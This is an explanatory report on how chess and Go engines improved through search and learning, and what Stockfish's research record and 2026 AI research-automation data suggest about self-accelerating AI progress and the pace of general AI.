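Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as a full search with less work. Suppose the engine has found that its first move is worth 3. If it then finds a reply that limits the second move to 2 at most, it can skip the other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. Pruning alone cuts the effective branching factor, the number by which the work multiplies with each extra level of depth, from about 35 to about six.

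The saving depends on trying the best moves first. Engines therefore search one level deep, then two, then three, and use each result to order the moves for the next search. They also store the scores of positions they have examined, because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position.

Engines get the factor below two by taking risks. With late move reductions, an engine searches only the first few moves on its ordered list to full depth and the rest less deeply. With null moves, it lets the losing side move twice in a row and drops the line if that side still can't recover. Null moves can mislead the engine in endgames where having to move is a disadvantage, and late move reductions can keep it from finding a subtle checkmate until it searches much deeper. Regan credits these two methods with much of the gain from better software.

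An engine can search much deeper when each extra level multiplies the number of positions by a smaller factor. With a factor of six, a 20-level search covers about 3.7 × 10^15 positions, which would take nearly two years at 60 million positions a second. With a factor of two, it covers about a million positions and takes less than a fiftieth of a second.

### Tree search guided by a network

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, but a neural network replaces the random games that earlier Go programs played out. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and a value, which is the result it expects on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Each simulation has three steps:

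1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
2. The network evaluates that position.
3. The program adds the value to the running average of every move on the path, switching the sign when the turn changes.

After a set number of simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the usual rule for choosing the most promising move, which is to pick the one with the highest

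Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the position. Suppose N is 100. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average of 0.10, so it scores 0.21. Move B has a probability of 0.1, four visits and an average of 0.05, but it scores 0.35 because the program has hardly looked at it. The next simulation therefore tries B. If B does badly, its average falls and the program goes back to A.

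*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports that AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions a second in chess, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, suggests why combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search works. Neural networks sometimes make large errors. Alpha-beta search can carry the largest error back to the current position, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, which lets errors partly cancel. Before AlphaZero, chess programs using Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than alpha-beta engines, and alpha-beta engines with neural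 networks couldn't compete with those using faster handcrafted evaluations. Since each method had seemed inferior when programmers tried it separately, no fixed split of the credit between search and learning can be quite right.

### How self-play improves the evaluation

AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself, running 800 simulations before each move. For every position, it records how the search divided its visits among the moves and who eventually won. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

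(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, π is each move's share of the search visits and p is the network's probability for that move. A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part improves the network's forecast of the result. The second makes its first impression of a position more like the conclusion it reached after searching.

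In Braun's example, a network ranks a move that wins a pawn highest. The search finds a dangerous reply for the opponent, so it spends more of its visits on a safer move. After training on positions like this, the network is more likely to favour the safer move immediately. The next search then starts from better estimates and can find subtler mistakes, which become the next training data.

### The same programs with and without search

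The table gives each program's rating when it plays by its network's move probabilities alone and when it uses search. The ratings come from different pools, so only the gains within each row are meaningful.

| Program | Game | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 5 seconds a move | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
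| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| Braun's model, 100,000 simulations | chess | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |
| ChessLFM, 30 times the time per move | chess | 1,687 | 2,001 | 314 |

The first row comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues. Without search, the network was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and more than 1,100 above Crazy Stone, although both of those programs used search. So learning alone had brought the network to about professional level, and adding search raised it far above that level.

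Network design mattered too. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games and gave them all the same search. A newer type of network added more than 600 points, and using one network for both moves and values added about 600 more. In a rating history, a gain of that size from network design alone would look like better learning.

More search brings diminishing returns. Braun's model reached a rating of 2,456 with 100 simulations a move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Each doubling added about 140 points between 100 and 1,000 simulations, and about 40 between 10,000 and 100,000. Without search, the model played roughly like a club player. Its ratings come from games against Stockfish. If they are comparable with human ratings, the model was slightly above the human record of 2,882 with 1,000 simulations.

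### Grandmaster play without search?

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play chess without searching. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. The 270-million-parameter network learned to predict those 15 billion evaluations. In a game, it rates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest.

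The network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against bots there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that people resign lost positions while bots play on, and that bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had some help from search in winning positions. When it rated all of the top moves as almost certain to win, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them, because the network otherwise tended to play on aimlessly without finishing the game.

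*CHSM8* (2026), which also tested ChessLFM, rates the 270-million-parameter network at 2505 against Stockfish, well below its rating against people. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses "master" rather than "grandmaster" for a similar network from the Leela project. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports the Leela network's puzzle results and its 5–0 win over a person rated above 2100, which are far from enough to establish grandmaster strength.

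A network can also look ahead internally to some extent. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a Leela network had learned to plan. "Without search" therefore means only that no separate program tries out moves.

The ratings in the table may understate how much learning could achieve without search, because these networks might become stronger if they trained to play without it. *Beyond Search-Imitation* points out that a network that copies a search learns from positions a searching player would reach, and that it copies the search's visit counts even when another move would suit a player who cannot search. The paper's alternative is to let the network play against itself without search and reward it for winning.

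### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Until play approached perfection, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points.

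Jones then varied how much the 9×9 programs searched during games. A program trained with ten times as much compute played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. This trade-off held until the program was examining only one position per move.

Whether more training or more search takes less total compute depends on how many moves the program will play. Suppose training takes T units of compute and search takes s units per move. Ten times the training takes an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of s on every move, so it lowers the total after about 9.6 × T/s moves. Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because training has to prepare the program for every position, while search has to solve only the one on the board.

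The exact rate may not hold in chess or Go. Jones's boards were small enough for the best models to play almost perfectly, and his searches covered no more than 512 positions. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similarly regular gains in Connect Four and Pentago. If its formula also applied to DeepMind's programs, networks up to 100 times larger would have made better use of the same training compute. But larger networks take longer to evaluate each position, so they can search fewer positions in the time a game allows.

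### Stockfish learns to evaluate

Stockfish has combined alpha-beta search with a learned evaluation since 2020. Its network design, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), came from shogi engines. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine recalculates only the affected parts and can run the network on an ordinary processor. The network learned from the scores that moderately deep searches gave to millions of positions, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*.

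The new evaluation gained 93 Elo points over the handcrafted version in 60,000 fast games and 89 in 40,000 longer ones. It ran at about half the speed, according to Copeland in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. At 60 points per doubling of speed, the slowdown took away about 60 points, so better evaluation of positions alone added around 150.

According to its release notes, Stockfish 14 is at least 400 points stronger than Stockfish 7, a leading engine of 2016. The switch to NNUE therefore accounted for nearly a quarter of the gain over five years, and later improvements to the network added more. By August 2023 the handcrafted evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, and the developers removed it.

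Networks are still improving. Monroe and colleagues designed a network that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusts the connections between squares to suit the position. It added more than 100 points to Leela Chess Zero, which then beat Stockfish in major tournaments. Stockfish 18 and 19, both released in 2026, also have new network designs, and each gained up to about 45 points over the previous version.

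All of this came after chess engines had passed the best humans. In shogi and Go, learning played a larger part in how engines passed the best humans.

### Training compute is missing from speed tests

Running an engine on a slower computer tests only the effect of the computing power the engine uses during a game. Learned programs use much more during training. AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours, using 5,000 TPUs to generate games, for a total of 45,000 chip-hours. The finished program played on four chips of the same type, which would take about 15 months to do as much computing.

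In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke estimates that Leela Chess Zero would play at about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium under tournament conditions. A computer from the 1990s running it might have beaten Kasparov, but nobody at that time had the computing power to train such a network.

The same problem affects the comparison between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, because only the later version has NNUE. The newer software improved play as much as a 32-fold increase in computing power during games. At the rate Jones found in Hex, about 19 times as much training compute could produce the same gain without any new ideas. This is only an illustration, because Stockfish trains differently and better search also contributed, but it shows that a gain can look like pure software progress when much of it comes from faster computers used in training.

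Hardware's share of about a third from 2013 to 2021 probably understates what faster computers contributed, because it leaves out the computing power used for training, including training by other projects. Stockfish 14's developers, for example, credited part of its improvement to a collaboration with the Leela team.

### Crossing human level within a training run

AlphaZero's progress during training was far faster than any crossing in the rating histories. The table gives the times from the 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues. Each run began with random play.

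| Game | Program it passed | Time to pass it | Whole run | Result of the final match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours | 57% of the points against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo | 2 hours | 12 hours | 91% of games against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 13 days | 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's lead in chess was modest. It won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, which corresponds to about 50 rating points. In the 2017 paper's match of 100 faster games, it won 28 and drew 72, a lead of about 100 points.

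The times depend heavily on the number of chips. Four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 chip-hours, so generating the same games on one chip would have taken more than two years. Training has also become more efficient since then. Braun's model trained for 2.5 days on eight graphics chips. It played 3.25 million games against itself, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million.

Researchers took 22 years to get from early attempts at programs that learn chess to AlphaZero. NeuroChess, described in 1995, won 13% of its games against the free engine GnuChess. KnightCap had reached master level by 2000, and in 2009 Meep won 13 of 15 games against international masters. Giraffe was about as strong as an international master in 2015, and DeepChess reached strong grandmaster level in 2016. These programs used different methods and hardware, so they don't form a single rating history, but they came much further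 apart in time than the stages of AlphaZero's training.

Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff concerns systems that people could have used, so it depends on calendar time. Nobody had a chance to use the versions of AlphaZero from its second and third hours of training before a better one arrived, so they don't count as the slightly worse systems he expects to come first.

The time a system takes to pass human level within a training run affects how much warning people would get. If a developer trained a system from scratch and tested it only at the end, it could pass human level without anyone seeing the intermediate stages. Testing saved versions during training would avoid this. Jones found that strength in Hex rose smoothly with training compute, so such tests might help predict how strong a system would become, though other skills may develop less evenly.

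Neither figure directly supports Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that improves itself in hours. AlphaZero's network improved through a training method that people had fixed in advance. His argument depends on how long an AI would take to find new methods. If it had to test each one with a full training run, the length of those runs would limit how fast it could improve. Even with thousands of chips, AlphaZero's full run for Go took 13 days.

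## What chess engine research says about self-accelerating progress

If AI took over AI research, the feedback would be stronger than in AlphaZero's self-play, because each improvement in AI software would supply more or better researchers to find the next one. Progress might speed up, or it might fade as the remaining ideas got harder to find. Chess offers some evidence because Stockfish's developers have recorded both their research effort and the resulting gains in detail since 2013, which is rare for software.

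### When progress feeds on itself

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for whole economies:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, so if A doubles, the same result takes half the computing power. E is the research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, perhaps because people duplicate one another's work. Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort.

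Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, those computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if r is above 1 (λ is larger than β) and slows down if r is below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can run two researchers, and four after the next doubling. The table compares two cases, one where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last and one where it takes one and a half times as many.

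| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed (r = 0.63) | Months | Papers needed (r = 1.71) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. But with r at 1.71, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and the model gives infinitely many doublings within eight months. In reality, r would have to fall as the software approached physical limits, but the software might improve enormously before then.

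### The estimate from Stockfish

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho fitted this model to Stockfish. They converted the engine's rating gains into compute-equivalent gains to get 255 measurements of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, which plays many games to check whether a proposed change makes Stockfish stronger. Their version allows for random fluctuations and occasional jumps, such as the switch to a neural network in 2020.

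The best fit had λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the number of tests made progress about 31% faster, while doubling the engine's efficiency made further progress about 28% slower. If effort had doubled whenever efficiency did, as it would with AI researchers on fixed hardware, the two effects would nearly have cancelled out, and progress would have slowed by only about 6% with each doubling.

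This slowdown is very gentle. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) would take about 13 months instead of ten. The threshold of 1 is only 1.2 standard errors above the estimate, so the data do not rule out acceleration. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the research, calls the chess result "some weak evidence against 'foom'".

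A simpler calculation divides the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in the number of tests (23%), which gives a very different answer of 2.4. But this works only if growth is steady. The fitted values imply that testing would have had to grow by about 67% a year to keep efficiency growing at 55%. Testing grew much more slowly than that, so the model implies that Stockfish's rate of improvement was falling.

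The data do at least suggest that testing effort affected progress. A model in which the number of tests had no effect fitted significantly worse than one in which it did (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted both models to the first 80% of the data, and the model that included testing assigned the remaining results about 16 times the probability. Using the same method on productivity in the US economy, they could not show that the number of researchers had any effect.

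### What could move the estimate

The number of Stockfish tests depends on both ideas and hardware, because someone has to propose each change and computers then have to play games to test it. This matters for estimating how fast AI researchers could make progress on fixed hardware. If AI programmers proposed ten times as many changes but Fishtest had no more computers, most of the changes would wait in a queue.

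The test counts also leave out work done elsewhere. Stockfish's neural network design came from shogi, and the Leela project helped with later improvements. A broader measure of effort would probably have grown more slowly, since a new project's own effort starts from a low base. That would raise r, because the same progress would have come from less growth in effort.

Progress may also affect effort. If successful changes attract more developers and computers, the improvement is partly a cause of the extra tests as well as a result of them. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to separate cause from effect, and warn that the influence of effort could be larger or smaller than their estimate.

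The conversion from rating points to computing power could matter even more, because r is proportional to the number of doublings in efficiency. The conversion formula gives a larger efficiency gain from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 than Hippke measured directly, and shrinking all the gains to match his result would lower r to about 0.65. If doubling the computing power added 73 points, as in the developers' one-minute games, instead of the formula's 99, r would be about 1.1. The standard error of 0.15 does not include this uncertainty.

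Stockfish's ratings also come from self-play, which exaggerates progress. Part of the exaggeration should cancel out, because the formula's value for a doubling comes from Stockfish self-play too, but nobody has measured how much of it cancels.

Finally, Stockfish is a mature program. In 2013 it was already far better than any human, and after more than five decades of work on chess engines, developers had found many of the easier improvements. Frequent draws between strong engines also hide some of the later gains. A younger field might therefore have a higher r.

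### No engine designed its successor

Even a perfect estimate of r would cover only half of the feedback loop. Stockfish's record shows how the engine improved as more human work and computing power went into it. It doesn't show the other half, in which better software adds to the research effort, because a chess engine that becomes twice as efficient is no better at programming. People supplied the ideas, so that half is an assumption in the model.

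Engines helped build their successors in two limited ways. They played the test games, and the scores from their searches were used to train the neural networks in later versions. A stronger engine can supply better training data, so some feedback existed, but there is little sign that it accelerated progress. The top engine ratings rose by about 50 points a year over four decades, and Stockfish's efficiency gains seem to have slowed even as testing increased.

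### Estimates for other software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding success. SAT solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources. The last column gives the simple ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in effort.

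| Software | Estimate of r | 90% range | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

All four estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Each estimate is based on a single average rate of progress and a count of people publishing papers on the subject. With so little data, most of the estimates stay close to the simple ratio. That ratio was almost three times too high in chess, the only one of these fields with a detailed history, so better data might lower the other estimates too.

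The figures for vision and reinforcement learning measure how much less computing power or experience a program needs for training. The argument about AI researchers on fixed hardware depends mainly on how many copies of them the computers can run, which is slightly different, although more efficient training could also produce more capable researchers.

### The case for crossing the threshold

Forethought expects progress to speed up at first, whatever the value of r. Once a company has trained an AI that can do all AI research, the computers used for training could run perhaps millions of copies of it. Forethought estimates that AI software had been doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that the doubling time could shorten to a month or two.

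Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on r, which Forethought estimates is between 1 and 4 for AI software today. The low end is close to the estimate for computer vision. For algorithms in general, Forethought compares a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and degrees, which gives an r of 4. The same kind of ratio was misleading in chess. Forethought also argues that the usual figures are too low because they omit better prompting and further training after the main run, and because new abilities matter more than doing old tasks efficiently.

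The pace of progress varies widely across this range. If the first doubling took a month and r were 3, the next three would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but the software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. An r below 1 therefore rules out continued acceleration, but progress could still be very fast for a year.

### Experiments need hardware

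As software improved in the past, computers also got faster, and researchers used the extra power to run larger experiments. To account for fixed hardware, Forethought lowers its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, so progress might or might not accelerate.

Ho and Whitfill, two researchers at Epoch AI, make a larger reduction. They treat research effort as a combination of labour and computing power, and estimate from AI companies' spending that computing power accounts for about two thirds. If AI increases only the labour, effort grows with roughly the cube root of the number of researchers, so eight times as many researchers would do only twice as much effective research. This divides r by three, which puts all their estimates for AI software below 1.

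By their figures, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025 and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. Weighting computing at two thirds and staff at one third gives an r of about 0.96, or 0.32 after dividing by three. By this estimate, progress would slow quickly on fixed hardware.

Dividing r by three assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of computing power. If they cannot, fixed hardware would prevent runaway progress even with a high r. Ho and Whitfill cite a study by Whitfill and Wu in which labour and computing power generally looked interchangeable. But under the assumption that experiments had to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, each strongly limited the other.

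Forethought answers that more efficient software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Chess gives some support to the idea that small tests are informative, since Stockfish's first neural network gained almost the same number of rating points in fast games as in longer ones. But many AI improvements may depend more on scale than this one did.

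A later Epoch AI newsletter estimates that AI software now becomes about ten times as efficient each year rather than three times, which would roughly double r. But it also argues that if much of the measured gain depends on ever larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, that part would stop growing when the hardware did. The newsletter's author thinks runaway progress probably won't happen, but gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year.

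Training time is another limit, since a new frontier model can take months to train. Forethought expects this to delay acceleration rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run, though that would leave less of the gain for making the next model more capable.

### Signs of acceleration in late 2026

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that these agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

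These figures do not directly measure how much faster research becomes. Even if agents could do 46% of all research work instantly, the remaining 54% would limit the speed-up to less than twofold. Staff also choose which tasks to give to agents, so the share of all research that agents can do may be smaller.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check this judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much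 of it was open to several interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be a delayed version of OpenAI's, which happened before agents could help much with research. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* supports part of this account, finding that the best scores on Epoch's own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

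The most dramatic figure comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training in skills such as reasoning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models. Loss on a fixed set of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

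This too might be progress catching up after a period of neglect, which was Christiano's explanation for AlphaGo. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and cites its president, Greg Brockman, describing a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Ordinary human work and unused computing power could then have produced a sudden drop once the company solved its technical problems. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain of it.

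As with AlphaGo, the size of the jump depends on the measure. Broad capability indices did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a long series of output words. A model can also improve greatly with no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, mainly because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

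Better measurements over a longer period could help distinguish these explanations. A new training method or the end of a backlog would probably raise the pace once, whereas AI research that speeds itself up with r above 1 should keep raising it. So far, nostalgebraist sees a single increase at each company, with roughly steady progress before and after. But Anthropic's faster trend is only about a year old, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks within seven months, so feedback from AI doing the research may have had little time to show up.

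## Whether games predict the pace of general AI

The rating histories help to forecast general AI only if other skills develop roughly as games did. Outside games, the time AI takes to cross the human range varies from about three years to almost four decades. In mathematics, AI went from unreliable multiplication to solving famous open problems in about three and a half years, far faster than programs crossed the human range in chess or Go, but the last part of that range took about as long as in Go. AI is still much weaker at work whose quality a computer cannot check.

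### The case against using games

A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play as many games as its developers' computing budget allows and learn from every result. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself without anyone having to judge its moves. A doctor or manager may wait months to find out whether a decision was right, or may never find out. Sceptics therefore think games offer AI the easiest possible conditions and expect slower progress elsewhere.

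The choice of games may bias the record in the opposite direction. A rating series grows long only if programs spend a long time within the human range. If AI takes two years to cross that range in half of all skills and 40 years in the other half, then on any given date it will be partway through 20 slow skills for every fast one, and someone who looks for long records will find only slow ones. Fast crossings leave short records because the tests soon become too easy. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

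The sample also lacks the slowest skills. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Nobody can time a crossing until it ends, so a skill that AI has failed to master for 60 years doesn't appear. It is hard to say whether this omission matters more than the shortage of the fastest crossings.

A rating also measures only one skill, while most jobs need many. If AI passes people at nine parts of a job within two years but takes 15 years to pass them at the tenth, an employer still needs a person for those 15 years. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor stress such gaps in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in validation but did far worse in hospitals.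 AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) describes a similar gap in vision, where models did well on the standard datasets but people still beat them in real use.

Such gaps could also make the end of the process more abrupt. If AI can already do nine of a job's ten parts, it can do the whole job once it manages the tenth, even if it improved at that part gradually. Someone who distrusts the game records could therefore expect change to be either slower or more sudden than they suggest.

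### The case for using them

Games still provide the longest objective record. Chess players had agreed on how to score a game long before anyone wrote a chess program, and developers can't dispute a loss. Most other records are much shorter. The annual ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, began only in 2010. The long trend in chess also gave a better forecast in 1990 than either of two papers by leading chess programmers.

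In chess, each equal gain in rating takes at least as many doublings of computing power as the last. Thompson, Ge and Manso, who also studied chess and Go, found that steady improvement in weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration took exponentially more computing power too. This pattern helps to estimate how much computing power the next improvement will need, but its date also depends on how fast people increase their spending on computing.

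### Draughts, StarCraft and image recognition

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates that draughts programs took about 38 years to go from beginner level, in about 1956, to superhuman play, in 1994. They may have reached beginner level as late as 1961, which would shorten the crossing to 33 years. Most of the dates come from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts found discrepancies among them. According to another AI Impacts page, a program played at amateur level by 1952, which would lengthen the crossing to 42 years. With any of these start dates, draughts took about as long as chess.

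The evidence for the StarCraft figure is much weaker. Korzekwa (2020), writing for AI Impacts, estimates that programs took about 21 years, from 1998 to 2018, to cross the human range in this video game, where players build armies and fight in real time. The start date is the year the game came out, and it rests on an impression, from private discussions with people who write StarCraft programs, that a program able to beat a new player was already possible then. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional who seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 tournament circuit, but that match was in StarCraft II, a later game. Korzekwa also notes that AlphaStar compares less well with people if it isn't allowed to give commands faster than they can.

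AI Impacts labels the end of the StarCraft crossing "superhuman" in its table but also describes it as "high professional level", which fits the evidence better. The crossing is counted from the game's release, so it can't be longer than the game's age. StarCraft programmers also began with far better computers than the first chess programmers had, so the 20-year figure may reflect the game's age as much as its difficulty.

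Image classification programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, on a test that allows five guesses at what a photograph shows. They had spent more than 14 years below the untrained level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). In chess, programs made their slower progress after reaching beginner level.

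The likely reason is that "untrained" means something different in the two cases. An adult who has never seen ImageNet has been recognising objects since infancy and lacks only practice with the test's categories, whereas a chess beginner has barely learned the rules. The human range should therefore be narrow for skills that everyone practises all their lives and wide for skills that take years of special training, and general AI needs both kinds.

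Progress in image classification was also less sudden than its reputation suggests. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of images in the 2012 competition, while every other team mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that this was less than ten years' progress at the earlier pace. This estimate is rough because the earlier pace is based on only two years of results.

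### Mathematics, from multiplication to open problems

Mathematics offers an example of general models, rather than systems built for one subject, crossing human level. The start of the crossing is the hardest part to put a date on. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked the leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently, and links to a paper from May 2023. A model can fail at long multiplication and still answer many school questions, so models may have reached beginner level before then.

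The next milestone is better established. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Other developers soon caught up, and in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that basically every frontier model has a gold from the latest Olympiad.

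AI systems began contributing to research mathematics within a year. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that by July 2026 they had made significant contributions on their own, and gives the unit distance problem as an example. These early successes were narrow. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest successes were answers to problems posed by one mathematician, Paul Erdős, and asked what made those problems unusual.

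Two months later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems across most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Complete computer-checked proofs came with 42% of the results. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction".

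On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. A person guided that proof, so it resembles the chess teams of humans and engines more than Deep Blue's win. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone. The choice of end date has little effect on the crossing time, because every plausible date falls between July and November 2026.

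A list of solved problems can mislead because it leaves out the failures, which a rating includes. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, produced a result on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. That would be a poor win rate for a chess engine, but these problems were a harder test than beating one champion, because nobody who had worked on them had solved them.

The company may also have chosen problems that suited its model. djbinder avoids this bias by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four.

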